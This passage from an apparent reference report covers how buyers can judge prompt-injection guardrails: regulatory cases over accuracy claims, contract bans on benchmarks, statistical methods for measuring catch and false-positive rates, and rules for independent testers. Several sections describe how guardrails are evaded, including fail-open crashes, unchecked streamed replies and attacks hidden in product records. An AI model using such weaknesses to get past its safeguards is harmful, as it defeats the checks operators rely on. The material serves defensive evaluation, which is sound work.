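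Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector for independent testing. The FTC declined, replying that evidence can include independent testing but that the existing terms were enough.

The IntelliVision order, another FTC *Decision and Order*, also keeps the evidence private. It requires the company to record both the number of images in a test and the number of different people in them. This is useful because several pictures of one person aren't independent trials, and neither are repeated runs of one attack.

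WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) reports that, for five years, the company, Pieces, must define any measurement of its AI's outputs that it advertises and explain the calculation. Pieces can avoid these disclosures by hiring an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. For a buyer, that would be weaker evidence than a published method, because Pieces would choose the auditor.

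### Cases in 2026

The FTC was still bringing cases over AI claims made to businesses in 2026. National Law Review's *FTC to Require Cox Media Group, Two Other Firms to Pay* (2026) reports settlements totalling $930,000 with three marketing companies. The FTC alleged that they had falsely claimed their "Active Listening" service used AI to target advertisements based on people's conversations. The dispute was over whether the service did this at all, so the case adds little on how to measure accuracy.

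The charge against the two smaller firms may matter more to guardrail vendors that sell through other companies. The FTC accused those firms of giving Cox Media Group marketing materials that misled Cox's customers (DLA Piper, 2026). A vendor that gives a reseller a false catch rate could face a similar charge. It is uncertain how far the FTC will take this theory, because in December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, another AI company, and criticised the breadth of a similar charge in that case.

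### Contracts that forbid publishing test results

Advertising law restricts what vendors can claim, but a vendor's contract can also stop customers from publishing their own test results. Such bans began in the database industry. In 1983, David DeWitt and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published a comparison in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then barred customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission, and other database companies adopted similar terms, now known as DeWitt clauses. Cylance's licence for its antivirus product contained one.

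Guardrail vendors' terms on publishing benchmarks vary. AWS's general service terms have allowed customers to publish benchmarks if they give enough detail for others to repeat the test and let AWS benchmark the customers' products in return. The first condition makes the results easier to check. Specialist vendors often negotiate contracts privately, so outsiders can't easily count how many ban publishing benchmarks. Several guardrail vendors have published test results for named rivals, which suggests that any bans aren't stopping everyone.

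US courts haven't settled whether these bans are generally enforceable. In 2003, a New York court stopped Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, from using a clause that restricted reviews and benchmarks. The court found the clause's wording deceptive but didn't rule that all such bans are invalid. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids many standard contract terms that stop individuals from reviewing products, but it doesn't clearly protect a company that signed a negotiated contract. The Delaware judge let NSS Labs publish its test of CrowdStrike's product without striking down CrowdStrike's terms.

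Even an unenforceable ban can deter a customer that doesn't want to pay for a lawsuit or lose access to the product. A buyer has the most power to get the clause removed before signing.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act doesn't generally require a guardrail vendor to prove or publish a catch rate. The Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. Under those rules, which the EU is phasing in, the provider of a high-risk system must state its accuracy in the instructions and make it resistant to attacks. A guardrail sold separately isn't high-risk merely because it blocks prompt injections. Safety components of critical infrastructure are high-risk, but the Act's introductory text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from that category.

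The EU AI Act can still affect the vendor indirectly. If a company builds the guardrail into a high-risk recruitment system, that company is responsible for the whole system's accuracy and security, and its suppliers must agree in writing to give it the information it needs to comply. The company could use that agreement to ask for the guardrail's test results, though the Act doesn't prescribe a test method or a minimum catch rate. Separate EU rules on misleading and comparative advertising also cover claims made to businesses.

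### Late action and few refunds

Authorities usually act long after the claims appear. IntelliVision began advertising its software as unbiased in late 2018, and the FTC announced its complaint against the company in December 2024. The BBC reported in 2022 on tests showing that Evolv's scanners couldn't reliably detect guns or bombs, two years before the FTC acted. If a vendor updates its guardrail often, the advertised figure and the evidence against it could both be out of date by the time authorities act.

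Customers may not get their money back either. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) cites a 2021 Supreme Court ruling that the FTC can't obtain refunds for ordinary deception under the law it used against Evolv. Holyoak thought even letting schools cancel their contracts exceeded the FTC's powers. Ferguson disagreed because cancellation only stopped future payments, although he called it "on the very edge" of the agency's authority. Companies can still agree to pay in a settlement, as the Active Listening firms did, but the Workado order includes no payment.

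The substantiation rule also doesn't require a company to produce better evidence, because the company can comply by dropping the claim, as Workado did. The email the FTC told it to send customers says it has stopped advertising 98% accuracy, but doesn't mention the 53% or any other figure.

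## How can a buyer measure a guardrail on its own traffic?

A buyer that can't see a vendor's test data can collect its own, and results from elsewhere are a poor substitute. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen prompt-injection detectors on the outputs of an agent's tools, such as calendar entries and payment records. At their default settings, the detectors wrongly flagged from none to over 90% of the harmless outputs. A ProtectAI detector flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in one simulated workplace, enough to interrupt 69% of the agent's tasks. Another detector, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of attacks on one benchmark and 2.1% on another, at a 1% false-positive rate both times.

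### Running the trial

A competent team could follow these steps:

1. Run the guardrail in observe-only mode, where it records a verdict and a score for each item but blocks nothing.
2. Choose the threshold on the first week or two of traffic, write it down with the product version and settings, and measure only on later traffic.
3. Draw random samples from both the flagged and the unflagged items, with no more than one item per conversation.
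4. Have two people label each item without seeing the guardrail's verdict.
5. Report the catch rate and the false positive rate, each with a 95% interval.

Several large suppliers let buyers test a guardrail without having it block anything. Amazon's guardrail has a detect mode, and AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes an interface that only returns scores between 0 and 1. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* lists an "Inspect only" option. The buyer should keep its existing defences on during the trial, because the guardrail won't protect anyone. The buyer should also test items in the exact format the guardrail will receive once deployed, because the format can change its error rate. When Liu removed the field names from tool outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%.

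Running a guardrail in observe-only mode can expose false alarms quickly. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for a working AI agent that, on its first day, wrongly flagged repeated star ratings as a sign of fabricated text. The error would have recurred daily, but the developers fixed it that day, and the monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days. This is evidence of few false alarms, but it doesn't show that the monitor would catch a real failure.

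Labellers who see a machine's answer tend to adopt it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to tag quotes from community conversations by theme, some with a language model's suggestions on screen. Those who saw suggestions often took them and felt more confident, but worked no faster. The model scored significantly higher when it was graded against their labels. Deciding whether a prompt is an attack can be just as subjective, so before labelling begins the buyer should shuffle flagged and unflagged items together and remove any scores or refusal messages that would reveal the guardrail's verdict.

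The labellers will read real people's messages, and the trial may create a new store of the most sensitive ones. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor*, for example, describes a logging option that records the full text of blocked prompts. The buyer should decide who may read the sample and when to delete the text. It can keep the scores and labels for longer. If names need masking, the buyer should mask them after the guardrail has scored the original text, since masking first could change the verdict. A hosted product sends the traffic to its vendor, so the contract should specify whether the vendor may keep the traffic or train on it.

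### Why reviewing only the alarms hides every miss

Suppose the guardrail checks a million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 4,200 | 994,800 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

The true catch rate is 80%. But if staff review only the 5,000 alarms, they will find only the 800 attacks the guardrail caught, and the catch rate will look like 100%. It would look like 100% even if the guardrail had caught only eight attacks. This is verification bias, which is common in medical research. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies.

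The buyer can estimate the false positive rate closely without knowing which passed requests were harmful. Treating all 995,000 passed requests as harmless gives 4,200 false alarms out of 999,200 harmless requests, which is still 0.42%. The buyer doesn't need to review every alarm either. In a random sample of 500 alarms, about 420 would be false, which would put the false positive rate between roughly 0.40% and 0.44%.

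To estimate the catch rate, the buyer has to look for attacks among the requests the guardrail passed, where they are very rare. A random sample of 10,000 of the 995,000 passed requests would contain two of the 200 missed attacks on average, and has a 13% chance of containing none.

The standard correction comes from Begg and Greenes. It assumes that the unreviewed items in each group resemble the reviewed ones. Let *F* and *U* be the numbers of flagged and unflagged requests, and let *p* and *q* be the shares of attacks that reviewers found in their samples of each:

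corrected catch rate = *F·p* ÷ (*F·p* + *U·q*)

Here *F·p* is 800, and each attack in the sample of 10,000 stands for about 100 misses:

| Attacks found among 10,000 passed requests | Estimated misses | Corrected catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | about 100 | 89% |
| 2 | about 200 | 80% |
| 3 | about 300 | 73% |
| 4 | about 400 | 67% |

All five results are quite likely for the same guardrail. With two attacks found, the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 97%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, warn of the same instability in medicine. In their example of 500 patients, finding one missed case instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. Labelling 100,000 passed requests would narrow the guardrail's interval to about 72–87% but would take one person nearly 1,700 hours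 at a minute per request.

The correction also assumes that only the guardrail's verdict affected which items people checked. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) points out that researchers can't test this assumption from the data they have. Doctors choose whom to examine for many reasons, but a guardrail buyer can make the assumption true by picking the items at random. The assumption would fail if the buyer checked only the passed requests that someone had complained about.

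Labelling errors matter much more among the passed requests than among the alarms. If labellers wrongly call one harmless request in 1,000 an attack, they will report about ten imaginary misses in the sample along with the two real ones, and the corrected catch rate will drop to around 40%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, similarly argues that when cases are this rare, correcting a classifier's count for errors gives a meaningless answer unless the classifier makes almost no false positives. A third person should therefore recheck every item labelled an attack, whether or not the guardrail flagged it, because rechecking only the apparent misses would again be discrepant resolution.

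### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

A guardrail's misses often have scores just below the threshold, so the buyer can label more items there and weight the results back. It divides the passed requests into score bands, samples at random within each band, and adds up:

estimated misses = sum over bands of (requests in the band ÷ requests labelled) × attacks found

Suppose the 200 misses fall into three bands, and the buyer again labels 10,000 requests:

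| Score band | Passed requests | Missed attacks | Labelled | Misses that each attack found stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 15,000 | 150 | 2,500 | 6 |
| Middle | 80,000 | 40 | 2,500 | 32 |
| Lowest | 900,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 180 |

A typical result would be 25 attacks in the first band, one in the second and none in the third. From this, the buyer would estimate 182 misses and a catch rate of 81%. The standard error of the estimated number of misses is about 60, compared with about 140 for a simple random sample.

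The estimate is least reliable in the lowest band, where any attacks are ones that the guardrail confidently scored as harmless. If a sample of 5,000 from this band contains no attacks, the whole band could still contain up to 540, by the rule of three. Finding one attack in the sample would add 180 misses to the estimate and cut the estimated catch rate to 69%. A buyer who skips this band to save money is assuming that it contains no attacks.

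*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tests a refinement that also favours items more likely to be errors within each band. In one image-recognition task with a 1% error rate, its estimate from 100 labels had about a ninth of the mean squared error of random sampling. Gains were much smaller on some other datasets, and the method can do worse than simpler ones if the scores are a bad guide to where the errors are. Every item that could be an error must also have some chance of being selected.

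### Planting known attacks

The buyer can add its own attacks to its traffic instead of searching for rare real ones. If it plants 400 attacks and the guardrail catches 320, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 76–84%, provided the attacks aren't minor variants of each other. For a company that receives ten attacks a month, this is the only practical way to get a usable estimate.

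A test with planted attacks assumes that they are as hard to catch as real ones. The text around an attack affects detection as much as the attack itself. PIGuard had trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions in one of Liu's tests, but only as short prompts. When Liu hid all 62 in product records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the records with familiar attacks and 55.8% of those with new ones. The buyer should therefore hide attacks in its own documents, in places where an outsider could write. Liu used product names, which a marketplace seller controls. It is safest to run the test on a copy of the live system.

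Planted attacks can also test the labellers. If labellers who don't know which attacks are planted recognise only 90% of the planted ones, they are probably missing some real attacks too.

### Estimating the total from two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of animals in an area by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. A buyer can do the same with two detectors. It runs both on the same traffic, has people confirm which alarms are attacks, and counts those that both detectors caught (*a*), those that only the first caught (*b*) and those that only the second caught (*c*). If the detectors are independent:

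attacks that both missed = *b·c* ÷ *a*

Suppose the second detector catches 600 of the 1,000 attacks. If its misses are unrelated to the guardrail's, the two will both catch 480:

| | Independent detectors | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Both caught (*a*) | 480 | 580 |
| Only the guardrail caught (*b*) | 320 | 220 |
| Only the second detector caught (*c*) | 120 | 20 |
| Both missed, in truth | 80 | 180 |
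| Both missed, by the formula | 80 | 8 |
| Guardrail's estimated catch rate | 80% | 97% |

In the right-hand column, the same attacks are easy or hard for both detectors to catch. The second detector therefore catches few of the attacks that the guardrail misses, and the large overlap makes the formula's estimate of the remaining attacks too low. Guardrails built on similar models or training data will probably overlap in this way, so a buyer should treat the result as a minimum number of misses.

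*Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* notes that independence can't be tested with only two sources. A third source can show that two of them overlap too much, but it can't reveal attacks that all three tend to miss. Choosing very different sources helps more. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* describes how researchers merged two official death registers because the registers depended on each other, then compared the merged list with church records. A guardrail buyer could merge two related detectors into one source and use confirmed incident reports as the other.

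### How many items are enough?

A buyer who wants to show that the false positive rate is below 0.1% needs 3,000 harmless items with no false alarms. But a good product can easily fail so strict a test. Larger tests can allow a few errors and still support the same claim with 95% confidence:

| Harmless items | Most false alarms allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% | If it is 0.02% |
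|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 22% | 55% |
| 6,300 | 2 | 39% | 87% |
| 10,600 | 5 | 56% | 98% |
| 19,500 | 12 | 81% | over 99% |

The buyer should pick one row before starting, because moving down the table after each failure would give a bad product several chances to pass. The larger tests add little labeling work, since people need to label only the flagged items.

To compare two products, the buyer should run both on the same items at matched false positive rates. McNemar's test then uses only the attacks on which they disagree. If *x* attacks were caught only by the first product and *y* only by the second:

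test statistic = (*x* − *y*)² ÷ (*x* + *y*)

If the two products were equally good, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. DKnownAI Guard caught ten more attacks than Lakera. If it caught 10 that Lakera missed, and Lakera caught none that it missed, the statistic would be 10, which is strong evidence that DKnownAI Guard is better. If those counts were 25 and 15, the statistic would be only 2.5, which is below the 3.84 threshold.

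For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference *d* between the catch rates, when the products disagree on a share *g* of attacks, the number of attacks needed is roughly 7.85·*g* ÷ *d*²:

| Share of attacks on which the products disagree | To detect a 5-point difference | To detect a 2-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 310 attacks | about 2,000 |
| 30% | about 940 | about 5,900 |

Few companies receive that many attacks during a trial, so they will usually have to plant them. But when both products run on the same live traffic, requests that both passed don't affect the difference between them, so people can label only the requests on which the products disagree, without searching for rare misses. The labels show which product caught more attacks and which raised more false alarms, but not whether either product is good.

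### Testing the whole system, including its failures

Once the detector looks acceptable, the buyer should attack a copy of the whole application with the guardrail off and then on, and count only the attacks that succeed with it off, as AMTSO recommends. The guardrail may stop fewer of these attacks than the detector flags, because companies often add exceptions for trusted users or certain tools, and these can override the detector. The buyer should log every such exception and compare how many ordinary tasks the application completes with the guardrail off and on.

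Some traffic may never reach the guardrail. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026) recommends checking whether any background task can call the model directly. MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy*, the manual for a connector to Amazon's product, states that the connector doesn't check replies streamed to the user piece by piece.

Products also differ in what they do when a check crashes or takes too long. By default, OpenAI's guardrail library lets the request continue and returns the same "not triggered" result it returns for a harmless item. Mend's *Error handling* describes a library that also lets the request continue by default but marks the failure, so the buyer can count it. MuleSoft's connector rejects the request if Amazon's service hasn't answered within five seconds.

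Guardrail failures change the error rates whether the application lets unchecked requests through or rejects them. If a guardrail catches 90% of attacks when it runs but fails to run on 2% of them, and the application lets those through, the real catch rate is 88.2%. It could be much lower if an attacker can cause the failure, for example with a very long document. If the application rejects unchecked requests instead, a 0.5% failure rate would raise the share of harmless requests refused from 0.1% to about 0.6%. The buyer can find out what the application does by cutting the connection to the guardrail during a test.

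### Measuring again after an update

AWS automatically updates the models underlying Bedrock Guardrails and advises customers to keep testing, according to its page *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. Some products let customers stay on one version. For example, *OpenAI moderation guardrail*, in Mozilla.ai's documentation, explains how to choose a dated version of OpenAI's moderation model instead of the latest one.

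A buyer can keep a fixed set of planted attacks and harmless items, rerun it every week and apply McNemar's test to the old and new verdicts. Suppose that after an update the guardrail misses 60 attacks it used to catch and catches 50 it used to miss. The statistic is only 0.9, so the overall catch rate may not have changed, but 110 changed verdicts justify checking which kinds of attack the guardrail now misses. A sudden change in the share of live traffic flagged is another warning, though the traffic may have changed instead of the product. The buyer should replace some of the test items regularly, because the vendor of a hosted product receives them every time.

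### What the buyer's own traffic can't show

This procedure measures performance against the attacks that arrived during the trial and those the buyer thought of planting. It can't measure how well the guardrail resists a skilled attacker who studies it. Liu also used fixed attacks and calls the detection rates upper bounds for that reason.

In an observe-only trial, the guardrail blocks nothing, so attackers get no sign that it exists and have no reason to change their methods. Once it starts blocking, some of them will look for a way around it, and the catch rate may fall below the one in the trial even if the vendor changes nothing.

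## What should count as independent evidence for a guardrail?

A trial on live traffic takes weeks, so a buyer can try only a few products and has to choose which ones from figures that other people produced. The scale, reporting form and tester rules below are this reference's own proposal for judging such figures. No standards body has adopted them, and their cut-off points are matters of judgement.

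### Five levels of evidence

| Level | Entry condition | Decisions it can support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsupported figure | The vendor publishes a number without describing the test | None, beyond asking for the test |
| 2. Documented vendor test | The vendor describes the cases, the labelling and what counted as a block, and gives counts for both kinds of error | Drawing up a shortlist; rejecting a product whose own figures are too poor |
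| 3. Reproducible vendor test | Outsiders can also get the items, labels and settings, and rerun the test | Comparing shortlisted products on those cases |
| 4. Outside test on unseen cases | Someone other than the vendor chose, labelled and scored cases the vendor hadn't seen, and the vendor can't block publication | Choosing finalists for a trial; buying without one where a missed attack costs little |
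| 5. Measurement in live use | The buyer, or a tester working for it, measured both error rates on the buyer's own traffic and settings | Setting the threshold, switching on blocking, renewing the contract |

Figures at Levels 3 to 5 also need the description and counts that Level 2 requires. The last column follows advice from France's AI evaluation institute, as summarised by the UK AI Security Institute, that evaluators with limited resources should first work out which decision a result will inform.

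A reproducible test ranks above a documented one because outsiders can find mistakes that a summary hides, such as wrong labels. A reproducible test still ranks below an outside test because all seven vendors that published comparisons came first in their own. Live measurement ranks highest because Liu's tests showed that error rates depend heavily on the traffic.

Buyers should grade each figure separately, since one document can contain both strong and weak evidence. No level of evidence justifies relying on a guardrail alone to prevent a catastrophe, because attackers can adapt after any test.

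Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a similar scale for audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Their four levels depend mainly on how much the auditor can see and whether it could detect deliberate deception. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months, and they say the top two levels aren't yet feasible. They also recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse when those conditions change. Guardrail test results should follow the same rule, so after a material change to a guardrail, a Level 4 or 5 figure should count as Level 2 evidence about the new version until someone repeats the test.

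### Two examples

The 96.5% catch rate that Li and colleagues report for DKnownAI Guard is Level 2 evidence. For Level 3, they would have to publish the 1,018 sampled items, their new labels and the strength of AWS's filters, which would take little work because the items came from public datasets. Level 4 would require a new test, because the company's own team chose the cases and settled the labels. The paper's 10% false positive rate is only Level 1 evidence for ordinary customer messages, because the test contained none. A buyer could reasonably use this evidence to shortlist DKnownAI Guard and Lakera, but not to choose between them.

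A test that followed SecureIQLab's plan could produce Level 4 catch rates, but the plan itself contains no results to grade. Under the plan, the laboratory chooses the attacks, runs each test case several times, keeps the vendors' test environments separate, and can buy a product if its vendor doesn't volunteer. According to AMTSO's register, the laboratory gave notice on 23 March 2026, eight weeks before it planned to start testing.

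To reach Level 4, SecureIQLab would have to publish the number of attacks and harmless items along with separate error rates. Its combined score shouldn't get a level until the laboratory publishes the weights. After vendors have received detailed scorecards, the laboratory allows limited retesting when a vendor proves a configuration error. If a scorecard reveals which attacks got through, the retest would need new attacks, because the vendor would have seen the old ones.

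### A one-page reporting form

A vendor or laboratory could attach the following form to any figure it publishes. The entries describe an imaginary outside test, and the last column gives an earlier case that shows why each line is needed.

| Field | Example entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and scope | Blocks prompt injections in English emails; doesn't scan images | Lakera's undefined "detection accuracy" |
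| Version and settings | Version 4.2, threshold 0.85, October 2026 | Azure's toxicity filter caught 84.0% or 3.6%, depending on the setting |
| Source of cases | The laboratory wrote 1,200 attacks; each worked with the guardrail off | Cylance's broken files |
| Labellers and blinding | Two people checked every flagged message and 2,000 others, mixed together, without seeing verdicts | Rechecking only the disagreements inflates the score |
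| Overlap with training data | The vendor hadn't seen the cases; it declares no training on their sources | Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop on new prompts |
| Harmless traffic | 20,000 emails from two customers, one per conversation | The DKnownAI test had no ordinary messages |
| Both error rates | Caught 1,056 of 1,200 attacks (88.0%; 95% interval 86.0–89.7%); flagged 24 of 20,000 harmless emails (0.12%; 0.08–0.18%) | AWS's "up to 88%", with no false positive rate |
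| Predictive value | 88% of alarms right if one email in 100 is an attack, 42% if one in 1,000, 7% if one in 10,000 | StepShield's doubtful 8.1% base rate |
| Attacker effort | Four testers had five days each and could see verdicts; three found a reliable bypass | Nobody adapted the attacks to Auto Mode |
| Funding | The vendor paid, and also buys consulting from the laboratory | Evolv's "fully independent" report |
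| Right to suppress results | None; the laboratory publishes on a fixed date | Cylance's licence terms |

Most of these fields have counterparts in the medical checklists QUADAS-2 or STARD, and the main addition is attacker effort. Mindgard's *Who Guards the Guardrails?* (2026) recommends that buyers ask vendors about several of the same items, including adaptive attacks and testing after deployment. With a fixed form, buyers wouldn't each have to ask separately, and they could easily spot blank fields.

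If a language model labelled the items, the form should include more detail about that model. Failure First, a research project that also sells services, proposes a disclosure card for models that grade AI safety tests. The card covers the model's exact version, who made and trained it, its known weaknesses, any conflict of interest, and what happens when the model changes. None of the benchmarks in the project's survey disclosed all of this.

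The project learned the value of such checks after using a small model to grade 10,944 results. A check of 20 of them then put the model's accuracy at 15%. The sample was tiny, but even the top of the 95% interval is only about 36%. On the card it then completed for the replacement grader, the project answered "false" to whether the grader's maker also produces any of the models under test, but went on to state that DeepSeek makes both the grader and one of those models. This looks like a slip, since the project disclosed the conflict. But software that read only the true-or-false field would miss the conflict, so someone other than the tester should read each completed card.

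### Rules for the tester

1. **Obtain the product as customers do.** To avoid getting special settings, as Qihoo's testers did, a tester should buy an ordinary account without revealing who it is. If it also has an account from the vendor, it can send a few hundred identical items through both and compare the scores. Brundage and colleagues suggest a related check for AI models, using statistical signatures to confirm that the audited model matches the deployed one.
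2. **Register the plan in advance.** The plan should fix the number of items, the settings, the main measures, the number of repeat runs and the rules for disputes. Otherwise a tester can choose the most flattering analysis after seeing the results.
3. **Keep part of the test set secret and renew it.** Because the vendor of a hosted guardrail receives every item, the tester should write new attacks for each round and publish some of the old ones.
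4. **Publish withdrawals.** The report should name each product that left, with the date and the reason. If the vendor left after testing, the tester should publish the results too, unless they would expose a flaw that attackers could use. In that case, it should delay publication until the vendor has had time to fix the flaw.
5. **Retest after material changes.** A new detection model, a new default threshold or a change in what the product scans should all count. Vendors don't always announce such changes, so the tester should also rerun a fixed set of 500 items every week and repeat the full test if more than 2% of the verdicts change.

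### Objections to the proposal

Small vendors may not be able to afford outside tests. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites a survey in which certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, took six months to a year on average. Many firms decided against it because of the cost.

The imaginary test in the form would take about 430 hours. Writing 1,200 attacks at ten minutes each would take 200 hours, checking about 2,000 emails twice at a minute per check would take 67, and the four testers would need 160. At $100 an hour, the labor would cost about $43,000, not including computing, set-up and the final report. But a laboratory can use the same attacks and emails for every product. If it tested 18 products, the number on SecureIQLab's list, the cost would fall to about $17,500 each.

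A start-up may still be unable to afford that, especially several times a year. Levels 2 and 3 are much cheaper because they mostly require a vendor to publish details of a test it has already run. A buyer shouldn't reject a small vendor merely for lacking an outside test, and can take a promising Level 2 product straight into its own trial.

Secret test sets create a different problem because readers can't check them. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible and enough detail for others to repeat an evaluation where feasible. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, the paper also accepts that evaluators should withhold some material to prevent misuse and contamination.

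A guardrail tester can let others partly check a secret test set. Before the test, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the test file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one item. When the tester later releases the file, anyone can confirm that it didn't change the items after seeing the results. For items that must stay secret, a second laboratory can check the labels on a random sample. Neither check shows that the attacks are realistic, so readers still have to trust the tester to some extent.

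*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that AI companies give their private tests to outside organisations, which could run them on more models without revealing the items. Guardrail vendors could do the same. If each of the seven vendors that have published comparisons supplied a test, an outside organisation could score each vendor's product on the other six vendors' tests. Vendors could then no longer raise their own scores through their choice of cases, though a vendor might still fill its test with attacks it knows a particular rival misses.

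Products that change weekly are harder to assess. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that an AI system that passed an evaluation last month may behave differently today. Automatic reruns can detect some changes, but a full outside test will nearly always describe an older version. A series of tests would help by showing how much results vary between versions. If a product's catch rate stayed between 85% and 91% over four rounds, the next version would probably perform similarly. If it moved between 60% and 95%, the latest result would be a poor guide to the next version's performance.

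Vendors will also tune their products to any test that influences sales. This benefits customers if the test resembles real attacks and the product also gets better at catching new ones. If a product catches 97% of the published attacks but 80% of new ones written in the same way, it has probably been tuned to the published set, and buyers should use 80% as their estimate of its detection rate.

### Who should pay?

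Laboratories don't have to depend on vendors' fees, and an experiment in India suggests that changing how auditors are paid and supervised can make a large difference. In the state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. Under the new system:

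- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee
- a technical agency rechecked a random 20% of readings without warning
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that pollution was within the limit in 29% of audits. Under the new system, they were 80% less likely to do so. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from using better auditors. The plants also reduced their pollution.

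The old audit system already had rules against cheating. Inaccurate auditors could lose their certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But a plant could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, less than it would cost to take the measurements. Guardrail buyers should be suspicious of an outside test if its price is lower than the cost of doing the work described.

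Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so their experiment can't show which one mattered most. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a guardrail's catch rate. Still, a testing fund could adopt all the changes by assigning laboratories at random and paying a second laboratory to repeat a fifth of the work.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund to which leading AI companies would each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose, pay and rotate the assessors. This would remove the direct link between an assessor and the company it assesses, but the companies could still threaten to stop contributing if they disliked the results.

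**Buyers** suffer from both missed attacks and false alarms, so a fund paid for by buyers would have the best incentives. It also looks affordable, since at the rates above, four rounds a year for 18 products would cost about $1.3 million, or $6,300 each for 200 companies. But a company can refuse to pay and still read the published results. The fund could offer members something extra, such as a say in which attacks and languages the laboratory tests.

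**Insurers** lose money if they misjudge a risk, so Brundage and colleagues see good reason to let them pay for audits of AI companies. But an insurer that covers security breaches has less reason to care about false alarms than about missed attacks, and it might favour a guardrail that blocks thousands of legitimate customers. It would therefore need to publish both error rates. Koivula and Tlaie add that insurers will find the risks of general-purpose AI hard to price and that clear liability laws would help.

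**Public bodies** don't need to please vendors and can publish their results for everyone. But research grants tend to pay for new methods rather than repeat tests. For example, the UK government's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund is for "innovative and novel" ways of assessing AI.

Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one payment model because evidence is so scarce. For guardrails, a buyers' fund with randomly assigned laboratories seems the best model to try first, perhaps started with public money.

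Vendors can support a test even when someone else pays the laboratory. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that the evaluation organisation METR used $400,000 worth of AI processing to investigate a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, on credits that OpenAI paid for. The funding line on the form should therefore include free accounts and computing credits as well as fees.

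### Existing proposals for AI assurance

Most recent proposals for third-party assurance (outside checks on whether AI systems and companies meet their claims) concern AI in general or the developers of powerful models. The UK government found that the quality of assurance services was unclear, and judged the market too young to accredit firms or certify their methods. It chose to start with a code of ethics and a skills framework that could later lead to professional certification. The computing society BCS supports this plan in *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance*, and says its own recommendations feature throughout. BCS had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals.

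American states have moved faster to set rules for AI audits. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California's governor signed laws in September 2026 that create a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organisations. Stan reports that California is due to certify verifiers by 2028. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* welcomes such laws and compares AI auditors to financial accounting firms. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that Illinois requires audits by a profession that doesn't exist yet.

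Other critics worry about weak audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, a meaningful step, but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors under the White House's AI accord. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments, so it could gain from stricter rules on who may perform them.

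AI companies give outside assessments more qualified support. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, says these assessments can build confidence in safety claims but recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves companies room to decide when an assessment isn't needed.

Official guidance on testing methods is also still general. NIST's *Proposed zero draft standard* outlines a framework for testing AI but avoids prescribing methods because they are changing quickly. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) introduces international guidance for outside evaluators on tests that software scores. That guidance covers language models, so guardrail testers would have to adapt it.

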